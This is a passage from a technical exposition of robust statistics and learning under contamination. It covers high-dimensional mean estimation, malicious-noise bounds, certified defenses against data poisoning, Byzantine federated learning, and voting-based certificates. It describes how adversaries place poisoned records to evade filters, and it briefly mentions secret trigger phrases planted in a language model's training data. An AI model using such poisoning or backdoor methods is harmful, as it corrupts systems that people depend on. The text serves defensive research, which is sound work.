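In general the error is of order ε√d, and more data does not reduce it. A Gaussian centered at this estimate has a total variation distance of 0.47 from the clean distribution, even though 99% of the records are clean.

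The ordinary breakdown point does not reflect how dimension affects the error. For the coordinatewise median, it is one half in any dimension, because an adversary can move the estimate without limit only by breaking the median of at least one coordinate. But the threshold breakdown point for an error of 1 is about 0.8% when the dimension d is 10,000, and it falls further as d grows.

Removing outliers before averaging does not solve the problem. In d = 10,000 dimensions, nearly every clean record lies at a distance of about √d = 100 from the mean. An adversary can put the bad records at distance 100 too, all in the same direction, and no rule based on distance from the center will find them. If they make up a fraction ε = 1% of the data, they shift the sample mean by 1. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) explains that the geometric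 median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the records, can also be off by order ε√d.

The best possible error is far smaller. The lower limit in one dimension is the median's maximum bias b(ε), and it stays the same in any number of dimensions. At ε = 1% this limit is 0.0127, a hundredth of the coordinatewise median's worst-case error.

### The Tukey median

John Tukey proposed a multivariate median in 1975 that comes close to this limit. A point's depth is the smallest share of records found on either side of any hyperplane through it, and the Tukey median is the deepest point. In effect, it has to be a reasonable median along every direction, including the diagonal ones that the coordinatewise median does not account for.

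Chen, Gao and Ren (2015), in *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model*, proved that its squared error for Gaussian data is of order

max(d/n, ε²),

and that no estimator can do better by more than a constant factor. For the coordinatewise median, the corresponding worst case is d·max(1/n, ε²). With a million records in 10,000 dimensions, the Tukey median can absorb on the order of √(nd) = 100,000 bad records before they matter more than sampling error. The coordinatewise median can absorb about √n = 1,000.

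The Tukey median nevertheless has the lower breakdown point. *Breakdown Properties of Location Estimates Based on Halfspace Depth and Projected Outlyingness* (Donoho and Gasko, 1992) showed that it is at least 1/(d+1), or about 0.01% in 10,000 dimensions, and that it can be as high as one third if the clean data are symmetric.

The figure of one third comes from an adversary who puts all the bad mass on one very distant point. That point has depth at least ε, since every half-space containing it contains the bad mass. In two or more dimensions, any point near the clean data has a hyperplane through it with the distant point on one side and at most half of the clean mass on the other, so the depth of the nearby point is at most (1−ε)/2. The distant point becomes the deepest once ε exceeds (1−ε)/2, which happens when ε > 1/3. In one dimension the adversary cannot do this, because a hyperplane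 cannot be tilted to avoid the distant point.

One third is a limit of the Tukey median and not of the problem. Peng and Neykov (2026), in *Minimax Rates for Robust Gaussian Mean Estimation Near the Breakdown Point*, found the best possible error under replacement contamination for every ε below one half. For a Gaussian mean with no further restrictions, the squared error is of order

max( d/(n(1−2ε)), ε²·log(e/(1−2ε)) ).

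The first term is the usual sampling error, but with n − 2k records instead of n, where k is the number the adversary replaces. Roughly, k forged records that support a different mean cancel k genuine ones. At 45% contamination, a million records therefore give the sampling error of 100,000. The second term grows very slowly near the breakdown point. Ignoring constants, the error it represents is 0.8 at ε = 45% and 1.3 at 49.9%. The estimator is used to prove the bound and is not a practical algorithm.

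The Tukey median is also hard to compute. To check that a point is deep, a program must check that none of infinitely many directions is bad, and the data look Gaussian along almost every direction picked at random. The problem is NP-hard in general, so there is probably no fast algorithm that always solves it. Diakonikolas and Kane describe a substitute that computes a one-dimensional median along each of about 2^d directions, up to a constant in the exponent, and combines the answers. For d = 10,000, 2^d has about 3,000 digits. Chen and colleagues estimate a covariance matrix with their own depth-based method, which they consider usable up to about ten dimensions.

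For decades, analysts had to choose between accurate estimators they could not compute and fast ones for which the tolerable share of bad records shrank as a power of the dimension d. *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2019), first circulated in 2016, gave the first fast algorithms whose error does not depend on d.

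### Why a shifted mean needs extra variance

The main idea is that an analyst does not need to find every bad record, because those scattered in random directions largely cancel out. Bad records can move the mean a long way only if many of them shift it in roughly the same direction, which raises the variance in that direction.

Suppose a share ε of the records shifts the mean by δ along some direction. On average, these records must lie at least δ/ε from the true mean along that direction. They therefore add at least

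ε·(δ/ε)² = δ²/ε

to the variance there, which should be 1. At ε = 1%, a shift of 1 needs bad records that are on average 100 standard deviations out, and they raise the variance from 1 to about 100. A shift of 0.1 roughly doubles it. A shift of 0.02 adds just 0.04, which is much harder to spot.

Unlike the depth of a point, the direction of greatest variance is easy to compute. It is the top eigenvector of the sample covariance matrix, and the variance along it is the matrix's largest eigenvalue.

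Conversely, a small largest eigenvalue guarantees that the sample mean is accurate, provided the clean records are stable. Diakonikolas and Kane call the clean records (ε, δ)-stable if removing any ε share of them leaves the mean within δ of the true mean, and the variance within δ²/ε of 1, in every direction. They prove that if the clean records are stable and the largest eigenvalue of the contaminated sample's covariance matrix is at most 1+λ, the contaminated sample mean has an error of order δ + √(ελ). The analyst can compute λ without knowing which records are bad, but has to assume stability because no check of the contaminated sample can confirm it.

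### The filter algorithm

If the largest eigenvalue is too big, the analyst can look for bad records along its eigenvector. For Gaussian data with known covariance, the filter works as follows.

1. Remove records that are absurdly far from the rest.
2. Compute the mean and covariance matrix of the remaining records, and find the largest eigenvalue and its direction.
3. If the eigenvalue is close enough to 1, stop and return the mean.
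4. Otherwise, project every record onto that direction, which gives each record a single number.
5. Find a cutoff beyond which there are several times as many records as clean Gaussian data would have, and remove all the records beyond it.
6. Go back to step 2.

In the example with 1% of the records at distance 100, the first pass finds an eigenvalue of about 100. Along that direction, nearly all clean records lie within 5 of the center and the bad ones lie near 100, so a single cut removes them. Removing bad records in several clusters would take several passes.

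The filter inevitably removes some clean records too. In Diakonikolas and Kane's version, the cutoff guarantees that fewer than a third of the records removed in any pass are clean, so the filter removes more than two bad records for every clean one. If 10,000 of a million records are bad, it removes fewer than 5,000 clean records in total, however many passes it makes.

The stopping rule has to allow for chance, because even in a clean sample the largest eigenvalue is about (1+√(d/n))², or 1.21 for a million records in 10,000 dimensions. An adversary can therefore add an excess of about 0.21 without being detected, but the certificate limits the resulting shift in the average to about √(0.01 × 0.21) = 0.05, which is less than the sampling error of 0.1.

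Donoho and Gasko found that various older methods that reject apparent outliers and average the rest break down at 1/(d+1) or less. The filter also rejects and averages, but it tolerates a fixed share of bad records in any dimension because the analyst supplies the covariance of the clean data, or a bound on it, instead of estimating it from the contaminated data.

### Error rates and the assumptions behind them

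The filter's error for Gaussian data is of order ε√log(1/ε), or about 0.02 at 1% contamination. The logarithm comes from bad records in the tails. About a fraction ε of clean Gaussian records lie beyond a distance of order √log(1/ε) from the mean along any given direction. Bad records at that distance look like an ordinary tail, but if they all lie on the same side, they shift the mean by ε times that distance.

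The calculation relies on thin tails. If the analyst knows only that the variance is at most 1 in every direction, the best possible error rises to order √ε, or 0.1 in the example. Suppose that 99% of the values along some direction are 0 and 1% are 10. All the values may be clean, with a variance of 0.99 and a mean of 0.1. Or the clean values may all be 0, so that the mean is 0 and the tens are contamination. Both explanations fit the data and the assumption, so any estimate is off by at least 0.05 under one of them. *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (2024) also notes that the increase to √ε is inherent in the weaker assumption.

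When only a bound on the variance is known, the filter has no Gaussian tail to compare the records with, so it removes records at random. Only the most extreme records can be removed, each with probability proportional to its squared distance from the mean along the suspicious direction. On average this removes at least as many bad records as clean ones. Diakonikolas and Kane show that, with probability at least two thirds, the number of clean records lost stays small throughout.

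The table gives the best possible error, up to constant factors, when n is large enough for sampling error to be negligible.

| Assumption on the clean data | Order of error | At ε = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, known covariance | ε | 0.01 |
| Tails no heavier than Gaussian, known covariance | ε√log(1/ε) | 0.02 |
| Bounded fourth moments, known covariance | ε^(3/4) | 0.03 |
| Variance at most 1 in every direction | √ε | 0.1 |

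Fast algorithms achieve the last three rates even under replacement contamination. None of the rates depends on d, but the required sample size does. For thin-tailed data the filter needs on the order of d/ε² records, a hundred million in the example. That is no more than the sample mean would need on clean data to reach an error of ε.

The theorems also require ε to be below some small constant, which the proofs do not optimize. They show that the breakdown point of the guarantee does not fall as the dimension grows, but give little indication of whether it is 1% or 20%.

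### Early experiments

Diakonikolas, Li and colleagues (2018, first published in 2017) report in *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* that a naive implementation of the filter removed no outliers in many realistic cases because its thresholds were too cautious. They tuned the cutoff until the filter discarded between ε/2 and 3ε/2 of the records, so the user has to supply ε. They also centered the projected records at their median instead of their mean.

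They then tested the filter on a laptop. For the mean, they set ε to 10% and used 100 to 400 dimensions, with 1,000 records per dimension. The errors of the sample mean, simple pruning, the geometric median and RANSAC, a method based on random subsamples, all grew with the dimension. The filter's error was almost the same as that of the mean of the clean records alone. (They published these errors only as curves.)

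The experiments on estimating the covariance matrix used an ε of 5% and 10 to 100 dimensions, with 200 records per dimension. In the higher dimensions, the filter's error was about 0.0001 more than the error of the covariance matrix computed from the clean records. The excess error of the best competitor, an algorithm by Lai, Rao and Vempala, was between 0.1 and 2.

These results are better than any estimator can guarantee. At 10% contamination, the worst-case error for the mean is at least 0.14 in any dimension, so an excess near zero shows that the artificial noise was far from the worst case. An adversary who knew about the filter would have hidden the bad records in the tails.

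Another test of the filter used genetic data from 1,387 Europeans, reduced to 20 dimensions. Plotting the data along their two main directions of variation produces a rough map of Europe. Adding noise points destroyed the map, and the filter mostly restored it. But the filter also removed some real people's records, particularly from Eastern Europe and from Turkey, which had just four. It cannot distinguish a small genuine group from contamination, so an analyst who cares about small groups should check which records it discards.

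Anderson (2025), in *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study*, later tested many estimators with fewer records than the theory requires. For Gaussian data with known covariance, modified versions of several methods typically had nearly as little error as the mean of the clean records. Anderson found embeddings challenging, but robust methods still significantly improved on the sample mean.

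### Deletion makes the problem computationally harder

For exactly Gaussian data, the best possible error is of order ε, with no logarithmic factor. Whether a fast algorithm can reach it seems to depend on whether the adversary can delete clean records.

The amount of clean variance that each kind of contamination removes helps to explain the difference. Suppose the adversary wants the variance to look normal, that is, equal to 1 in every direction. Additive contamination thins out the clean records evenly by a share ε, which removes only ε of variance. Bad records that shift the mean by δ add δ²/ε, so δ can be at most about ε, or 0.01 in the example. An adversary who can delete records will remove the most extreme clean ones. The outermost 1% of a Gaussian accounts for about 0.08 of its variance, so removing it allows a shift of about √(0.01 × 0.08), or 0.03.

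In the additive case, an adversary can still gain a little by raising the variance slightly. *Robustly Learning a Gaussian* (Diakonikolas, Li and colleagues, 2017) addresses this by examining many directions at once. A clean record is quite often far from the mean in one direction, but rarely in several perpendicular ones. The paper's filter uses this to clean up all but a few directions, and an exhaustive search handles the rest. The method achieves an error of order ε in polynomial time, even if the adversary sees the clean records before adding the bad ones. Its worst-case error can come within a factor of about √2 of the theoretical minimum, or around 0.018 at 1% contamination.

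Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart (2016), in *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-Dimensional Gaussians*, give evidence that no fast algorithm can do the same in the total variation ball, where the adversary can also delete records. They consider statistical query algorithms, which never see individual records and can only request averages of functions of the data, each accurate to within a small tolerance. Most standard methods, including the filter, fit this description.

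The hard cases are distributions that are exactly Gaussian in every direction but one. Along that hidden direction, the adversary adds and deletes records so that the mean, the variance and many higher moments match those of a standard Gaussian, although the true mean lies elsewhere. An algorithm therefore can't detect the corruption from low-order moments, and there are too many higher-order moments to check them all. Guessing the direction is also impractical, because there are exponentially many nearly perpendicular candidates. To improve on ε√log(1/ε) by more than a constant factor, a statistical query algorithm needs either exponentially many queries or answers so precise that simulating them takes more than polynomially many records.

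This is strong evidence, but not proof, that the problem is hard for every algorithm. Maleki, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Statistics*, point out that statistical query bounds are sometimes too pessimistic. For the problem of finding a signal in a noisy four-dimensional array of side p, the bounds predict that fast algorithms need at least about p³ samples, but a known spectral method needs only about p².

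The disputed factor √log(1/ε) matters little in practice, since it is 2.1 at 1% contamination and only 3.7 at one in a million. A bigger gap appears, even in Huber's model, when the analyst knows that only k of the d entries of the mean differ from zero. A slow robust method then needs about k·log d records, while Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart show that fast statistical query algorithms need nearly k². For k = 100 and d = 10,000, ignoring constants, that is 900 records against 10,000.

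### Sources with different corruption rates

All these results assume one contamination fraction for the whole dataset, but large datasets often combine sources of very different quality. In *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates*, Chaudhuri, Li and Courtade (2025) ask how to use such datasets when the analyst knows at least roughly how likely each record is to be corrupted.

Their method is to pick a threshold t, throw away every record whose corruption rate is above t, and treat the rest as if all of them had rate t. If N(t) records remain, the squared error for Gaussian data is of order

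d/N(t) + t²,

and the analyst chooses the t that makes this smallest.

Suppose one source has 10,000 records with a 1% corruption rate and another has a million with a rate of 20%. The formula gives the following errors, again without constants.

| Dimensions | Good source only | Both sources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.014 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 10,000 | 1.0 | 0.22 |

Adding a source with a hundred times as much data doesn't improve an estimate of the average in one dimension if a fifth of the added data may be bad. It does help in 10,000 dimensions, because the good source is too small to be much use alone.

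Chaudhuri and colleagues prove that no estimator can beat thresholding by more than a constant factor if the data are one-dimensional Gaussians or lie within a ball of known radius. For Gaussians in many dimensions, their upper and lower bounds on the squared error differ by a factor of √d, which is 100 in the last row of the table. A method that gives dirtier records less weight instead of discarding them might therefore do much better. They propose such methods but have not proved that these methods close the gap.

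### Confidence sets when ε is unknown

If the analyst knows ε, a ball around a robust estimate needs a radius of order √(d/n) + ε. If the analyst knows only that ε is at most 5%, the smallest possible diameter in Huber's model is, as *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions* shows, of order

1/√log(n/d) + 1/√log(1/ε).

With a hundred million clean records in 10,000 dimensions, this radius is 0.33, compared with 0.01 if the analyst knows that the data are clean. As with a single mean, a ball simply widened to allow for 5% contamination is better in practice. Its radius is about 0.06 by the same rough calculation.

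In d dimensions, the optimal set consists of all points that satisfy a one-sided confidence bound along every direction, and computing it takes time exponential in d. A statistical query algorithm that guarantees a diameter of order 1/√m needs either exponentially many queries or d^m records, up to a constant in the exponent.

An algorithm that takes more than polynomial time roughly matches that bound. It starts from a robust estimate of the mean and tries to reweight the records so that their first m moments match those of a Gaussian centered at that estimate. The resulting set is larger than the optimal one by a term of order 1/√m. Even with m = 4, for which that term is 0.5, the algorithm would need about 10¹⁶ records in 10,000 dimensions if the constant in the exponent were 1. But a point estimate with the best possible error takes only polynomial time in Huber's model.

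## An error bound for a classifier trained on partly malicious data

A classifier sorts inputs into categories, for example emails into spam and legitimate mail. Its error is the probability that it mislabels a fresh input. This is a single number, like the failure rate of a machine, but here the analyst uses the same data to choose the classifier and to measure its mistakes. Some classifiers do well on the sample by luck, and the analyst is more likely to choose those, so an error bound has to allow for the chosen classifier doing worse on fresh inputs than on the sample.

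Suppose the analyst picks a rule h from a finite set H after seeing m independent labeled examples. For one fixed rule, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that its share of mistakes in the sample differs from its true error by ξ or more to 2·exp(−2mξ²). Adding up these chances over all the rules gives an ordinary generalization bound. With probability at least 1−δ, every h in H satisfies

true error(h) ≤ training error(h) + √( ln(2|H|/δ) / (2m) ).

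With a million candidate spam filters, 100,000 emails and δ = 5%, the last term is 0.94%. A filter that mislabels 1% of the training emails therefore has a true error of at most 1.94%. Diochnos (2026) explains in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* that for infinite sets of rules, a measure of the set's richness, such as the VC dimension, replaces ln|H|.

In Leslie Valiant's 1984 model of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, an algorithm must be guaranteed in advance to output, with probability at least 1−δ, a rule with error at most r, whatever the distribution of inputs. Servedio (2025) points out in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* that the model measures error on the same distribution that supplied the training examples.

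If a share ε of the training emails comes from somewhere else, the bound still holds, but for the mixture P′ and not for the clean distribution P. The mixture inequality then gives

clean error(h) ≤ mixture error(h) / (1−ε).

At 1% contamination, the limit rises from 1.94% to 1.96%. It hardly changes if the adversary reads the clean emails before adding the bad ones, because the clean emails are still an ordinary random sample and the filter makes no more mistakes on them than on the whole training set. Under replacement contamination, the adversary may have deleted 1,000 emails that the filter gets wrong, so the limit rises to 2.94%.

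Taken literally, the converted bound stays below 100% until ε reaches about 98%. But it is only useful if some filter has a low error on the contaminated data, and the adversary can prevent that. The promise an analyst can make in advance is weaker. Suppose H contains a rule that is perfect on clean data. That rule errs on at most a share ε of the mixture, so with enough data the rule with the fewest training mistakes has a mixture error of at most about ε. Its clean error is then at most about

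ε / (1−ε).

This error bound is vacuous at ε = 1/2, and at ε = 1/3 it guarantees no better accuracy than a coin toss. Choosing the rule with the fewest training mistakes is called empirical risk minimization.

### Malicious noise and its error floor

In general, no other method of choosing a single rule can guarantee a lower error. The proof uses the malicious-noise model, which Valiant proposed in 1985 and Michael Kearns and Ming Li analyzed in 1993. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) classes this model as additive contamination. The model is the same as Huber's, except that the adversary may choose each bad input and its label based on the earlier examples.

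Kearns and Li proved that no algorithm can guarantee an error below r if the malicious rate is r/(1+r) or more. Equivalently, no algorithm can guarantee an error below ε/(1−ε) at a malicious rate of ε. Diochnos gives a short version of the proof.

Suppose two possible target rules agree on an input u but disagree on another input v. In the clean data, v has probability r and u has probability 1−r. Whenever the adversary supplies an example, it submits v with the wrong label. The training data then contain v with the right label at rate (1−ε)r and with the wrong label at rate ε. If r = ε/(1−ε), these rates are equal and both target rules produce the same distribution of training data, so the algorithm has no basis for choosing between them. Whichever label it gives v, it is wrong under one of the two targets, and its error there is r.

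For ε = 1%, the floor is 1/99, or about 1.01%. A sample of 100,000 examples contains u about 98,000 times and v about 1,000 times with each label. A sample ten times as large would have the same proportions.

A classifier that may toss a coin can guarantee a lower error. In the example, a coin toss on v is wrong half the time under either target, which halves the error. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) proves that an algorithm can do this for every set of rules with finite VC dimension, using a number of examples proportional to that dimension. Earlier work had either needed more examples than there are possible inputs, or reduced the error by only a seventh. Blanc's algorithm looks for a randomized prediction that does well on every large subset of the data that some rule in H fits perfectly. The clean examples must form one of these subsets, so the algorithm doesn't need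 to identify them.

Replacement contamination roughly doubles the lower bound on error for ordinary classifiers, because the adversary can relabel half of the occurrences of v, which allows v to have clean probability 2ε. The table gives the lowest error that an algorithm can guarantee for every distribution of inputs, ignoring sampling error.

| Contamination ε | Additive, fixed answers | Additive, randomized | Replacement, fixed answers | Replacement, randomized |
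|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01% | 0.51% | 2% | 1.5% |
| 5% | 5.3% | 2.6% | 10% | 7.5% |
| 10% | 11.1% | 5.6% | 20% | 15% |
| 20% | 25% | 12.5% | 40% | 30% |

Blanc also shows that a trustworthy sample of unlabeled inputs lowers the last column to ε. The coin tosses are often unnecessary, because if no single input is common, fixing the random answers in advance gives an ordinary classifier with about the same error.

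All these lower bounds are worst cases over distributions. The proof relies on a clean distribution with a rare input about which the rest of the data give no information. According to *Efficient PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate* (2024), Kearns and Li's limit applies if the distribution of inputs is unrestricted. With suitable assumptions about the inputs, the paper's algorithm learns linear classifiers at a malicious rate that need not shrink with the target error.

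The adversary's power comes from choosing the inputs. Suppose that instead a random share ε of the labels is flipped, with ε below one half. A rule with clean error r then disagrees with the data at a rate of

ε + (1−2ε)·r,

so the rule with the lowest clean error also has the fewest expected disagreements. With 10% of labels flipped, a perfect filter disagrees with 10% of the labels and a filter with 2% error disagrees with 11.6%. Dividing by 1−ε would only limit the second filter's error to 12.9%, but an analyst who knows how the noise arose can recover the 2%. Reaching a target error r takes at most

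2·ln(2|H|/δ) / (r²·(1−2ε)²)

examples. For the million filters and r = 1%, that is about 550,000 examples at 10% noise and 8.8 million at 40%.

Diochnos shows that the problem requires no more examples if an adversary decides whether to flip each randomly selected label. On average, only a minority of the labels on any given input are wrong, whereas the malicious adversary can place all its examples on v.

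### Inputs too rare for the bound to cover

An error bound is an average over inputs. It can be small even though the classifier fails on every input of a certain kind. Let a slice be a set of inputs with clean probability π, for instance emails in one language. Mistakes inside the slice are part of the total, so if the total error is r,

error within the slice ≤ r/π.

With a total error of 1%, the classifier mislabels at most 10% of a slice that makes up a tenth of all emails. For a slice that makes up 1%, the limit is already 100%. For a slice of 1 in 10,000, the formula gives 0.01/0.0001 = 100, or 10,000%, which rules nothing out because an error rate can't exceed 100%. The filter can mislabel that entire slice and add only 0.01 percentage points to its total error. In general, the bound doesn't limit the error on any slice whose share of all emails is smaller than r.

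To limit the error in this slice to 10%, the analyst would need a total error of at most 0.001%. Even on clean data, the margin in the generalization bound becomes that small only with about 88 billion emails. A sharper bound for filters that make no training mistakes requires about 1.7 million. If the malicious noise rate is above 0.001%, or one email in 100,000, no amount of data is enough to guarantee a total error that low.

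Combining the slice formula with the floor gives the guarantee's breakdown point for a slice, which is where the limit ε/((1−ε)π) reaches 100%. This happens at ε = π/(1+π), which is almost exactly π when π is small. For a slice containing 1 in 10,000 emails, ten malicious emails in 100,000 are enough to reach it. In Kearns and Li's proof, v is such a slice, and an adversary with that many examples can make its label impossible to learn, so the breakdown point is not just the result of a loose calculation.

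An analyst who cares about a rare slice can test it separately. As with the machine, 3,000 tests without a failure would limit the error within the slice to 0.1%. But finding 3,000 such emails by random sampling would take a search through about 30 million. Some dangerous inputs, such as texts containing a secret trigger phrase planted in a language model's training data, almost never occur in clean data. Certifying individual predictions instead avoids averaging.

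### A certified defense from 2017

Malicious-noise theory gives limits for the worst possible distribution. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) instead asked how much damage an attacker could do on a particular dataset. Their attacker knows the clean training data and the defender's algorithm, and adds bad records without changing the clean ones. The defender removes outliers and then trains a support vector machine (SVM), a linear classifier, by minimizing the hinge loss. This penalty is zero for inputs well on the correct side of the boundary and grows with distance on the wrong side.

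Write a for the number of bad records per clean record, so that a = ε/(1−ε). The certificate rests on a chain of three steps:

1. The loss on new clean data is close to the loss on the clean training data, if the model does not overfit.
2. The loss on the clean training data is at most the loss on all the training data, because no record has a negative loss.
3. The trained model minimizes the loss on all the data, so its total is no higher than that of any other model θ, even if the attacker picks the worst records for θ.

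Together these steps limit the loss on new data to approximately

average clean loss of θ + a · (largest loss of θ on any record that passes the outlier filter).

Any θ gives a valid limit, so the algorithm looks for the θ with the lowest limit. It repeatedly finds the worst permitted record for the current model and then adjusts the model to reduce the damage. The records it finds form an actual attack. If the attack does nearly as much harm as the limit allows, neither can be improved much.

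They first let the defender use the true center of each class to identify outliers, which is an unrealistic advantage. They then made the defender estimate the centers from the poisoned data. The datasets were images of the digits 1 and 7 (MNIST), photographs of dogs and fish (Dogfish), and movie reviews from IMDB.

| Dataset | Class centers | Bad records per 100 clean | Error before | Error under attack |
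|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1 vs 7 | True | 30 | 1% | At most 4% |
| Dogfish | True | 30 | 1% | At most 4% |
| IMDB | True | 3 | 12% | 23% |
| MNIST 1 vs 7 | Estimated | 30 | 1% | 40% |
| Dogfish | Estimated | 30 | 1% | 22% |

With 30 bad records per 100 clean ones, a contamination fraction of 23%, the certified limits on the error were 7% and 10% for the two image datasets when the filter used the true centers. When the filter used estimated centers, the attacker could shift them and so move the filter, which let more damaging records through. The image datasets were still certifiably safe up to 5 bad records per 100.

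The IMDB attack added 11 percentage points to the error, more than the malicious-noise floor might lead one to expect. If the defender could find the linear rule with the fewest training mistakes, 3 bad records per 100 clean ones would add at most 3 points, ignoring sampling error. The attack probably did more damage because the hinge loss lets one extreme record outweigh many ordinary ones, while a count of mistakes treats all records equally. But minimizing that count is often computationally infeasible. Diochnos gives an example that is hard even though the rules only check whether all of certain features are present.

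Besides assuming no overfitting, the certificate assumes that the outlier filter does not remove important clean records, and it requires a convex loss, which excludes neural networks. It also must be computed from clean data, which a defender under attack does not have. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore recommend it for comparing defenses at the design stage, not for guaranteeing a deployed system.

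### Why some datasets resist poisoning

*What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (Suya, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested the strongest known attacks on several datasets, with no defense in place and 3 malicious records for every 100 clean ones. The attacks mostly did about equally well on any one dataset, but their success varied greatly between datasets.

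To explain this, they projected the data onto the direction that the clean classifier uses to separate the classes. In that direction, they compared the distance between the class averages with the spread within each class and with the width of the region where the attacker may place records. The table shows their results for SVMs. Adult contains census records, Enron contains emails, and the filtered version of Enron omits the 3% of emails nearest the boundary.

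| Dataset | Error before | Increase (percentage points) | Distance ÷ spread | Distance ÷ permitted width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1 vs 7 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| MNIST 6 vs 9 | 0.3% | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult | 21.5% | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| MNIST 4 vs 9 | 4.3% | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish | 0.8% | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron | 2.9% | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Enron, filtered | 0.2% | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

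A classifier's error on clean data is a poor predictor of how much an attack will increase it. The filtered Enron classifier made the fewest mistakes before the attack and had the largest increase in error, while the Adult classifier was inaccurate from the start but hardly got worse. The two ratios predict the increase much better. If the classes are compact and far apart, the attacker has to move the boundary a long way before the boundary reaches many clean records. If the permitted region is narrow, no single bad record can have a very large loss.

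Suya and colleagues proved both effects exactly for a simplified one-dimensional problem with Gaussian classes. For general data, they derived an upper limit like the 2017 certificate, in which the permitted width determines the largest loss. The evidence from real datasets is only a correlation across a few cases. Narrowing the permitted region on Enron with an outlier filter reduced the attacked classifier's error only a little, from 34.8% to 28.8%.

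### Training on data from many contributors

In distributed or federated learning, contributors keep their data and jointly train a model through a central server. At each step, the server sends out the current model, each contributor returns a gradient (how fast its own average loss changes with each parameter), and the server combines the gradients to update the model. A dishonest contributor, called Byzantine in the literature, can return anything. The contamination fraction ε is now the share of dishonest contributors, and the goal is to minimize the average loss of the honest ones.

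If all honest contributors have similar data, a robust average such as a median can tolerate any dishonest share below one half. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, showed that the tolerable share is lower when honest contributors differ. They measure the differences with two numbers, G and B. If gᵢ is the gradient of honest contributor i and ḡ the honest average, then at every setting of the parameters

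average of ‖gᵢ − ḡ‖² ≤ G² + B²·‖ḡ‖².

G allows for disagreement that remains even at the best model, while B allows for disagreement that grows as the model gets further from it. For example, if two honest contributors have gradients θ and 0, the average is θ/2 and each differs from it by θ/2. This difference grows without limit as θ grows, so no fixed G is large enough on its own, but G = 0 and B = 1 are enough. Disagreement can grow without limit even in ordinary least-squares regression.

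The breakdown point is then

1 / (2 + B²).

It is 1/2 for B = 0, 1/3 for B = 1 and 1/6 for B = 2.

The proof again relies on two situations that the server cannot tell apart. Take B = 2 and twelve contributors. The data of the first two favor a model at some point z, the data of the last two favor a model at 0, and the other eight have losses with gradients close to zero everywhere. If the last two are dishonest, the right answer is near z, but if the first two are dishonest, it is 0. The server receives the same gradients either way, so any model it chooses is far from the right one in at least one case.

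The damage depends on how far away z can be, and only the limit on disagreement among honest contributors restricts that distance. In the first case, two of the ten honest contributors have some gradient g and eight have a gradient of about zero. The average is g/5, with squared length 0.04‖g‖², and the average squared deviation from it is 0.16‖g‖². The ratio of the deviation to the squared length is 4, which equals B². The condition therefore holds however large g is, so z can be arbitrarily far away and the error is unbounded. In general, with n contributors of whom f are dishonest, the ratio is (n−2f)/f, which is at most B² when f/n is at least 1/(2+B²).

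The limit of one half still applies in effect, because there are as many dishonest contributors as honest ones whose data bear on the question. The eight with flat losses add to the honest majority, but their data do not help answer the question. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) notes that a server cannot distinguish a dishonest contributor from an honest one with unusual losses.

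Below the breakdown point, the model's excess loss can still be as large as a constant times

G²·ε / (1 − (2+B²)ε).

With 5% dishonest contributors, the factor multiplying G² is 0.06 for B = 0 and 0.07 for B = 2. With 15%, it is 0.21 for B = 0 and 1.5 for B = 2. Allouah and colleagues proved that gradient descent with a good robust average achieves an error of this order. They knew of no averaging rule that achieves this all the way up to the breakdown point.

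In the main experiment, ten honest contributors each held images of a single digit from MNIST, so their data differed about as much as possible. Between one and nine dishonest contributors sent gradients with the sign reversed. All four robust averaging rules failed once the dishonest share exceeded about a quarter, which the older limit of one half could not explain. But the experiment doesn't test the formula precisely, because B is defined over all possible parameter settings and the researchers could only estimate it from points along one line. *On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression* (2026) instead studies how the differences between gradients change during training.

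For convex losses, the formula B² = 2L/μ − 1 gives a safe value of B, where L is the largest curvature of any honest contributor's loss and μ is the smallest curvature of the average honest loss. This value can be very pessimistic. If L is ten times μ, B² is 19 and the guaranteed tolerance cannot exceed 1/21, or 4.8%.

A second experiment, on least-squares regression, compared the theoretical bound on the loss with the measured loss. Twenty honest contributors each held one data point, and between one and nineteen dishonest ones used four different attacks. The bound followed the shape of the measured losses quite well. But once more than a quarter of the contributors were dishonest, the bound was higher than the loss of the untrained model, so it no longer guaranteed that training had reduced the loss.

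A contributor who follows the protocol but trains on bad data has less freedom than one who can send any gradient. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (2025) finds that arbitrary gradients also harm a model's performance on new data more than poisoned training data does. A server that could verify how each contributor computed its gradient would therefore face a weaker adversary, even if it could not check the data.

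## A prediction certified by voting among separately trained models

An average error bound cannot protect every input, and many attackers care about only one, such as an email they want to get past a spam filter. A pointwise certificate guarantees that no adversary who changes at most k training examples can alter the prediction on a given input.

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) introduced a way to compute such certificates for neural networks. The certificates hold no matter which examples the adversary adds or deletes. The method has three steps.

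1. Compute a hash of each training example, which is a number that depends on that example alone, and use it to assign the example to one of S disjoint shards. (For images, Levine and Feizi added up the pixel values and took the remainder after division by S.)
2. Train one model on each shard, separately from the others.
3. Let every model vote on a new input, and return the class with the most votes.

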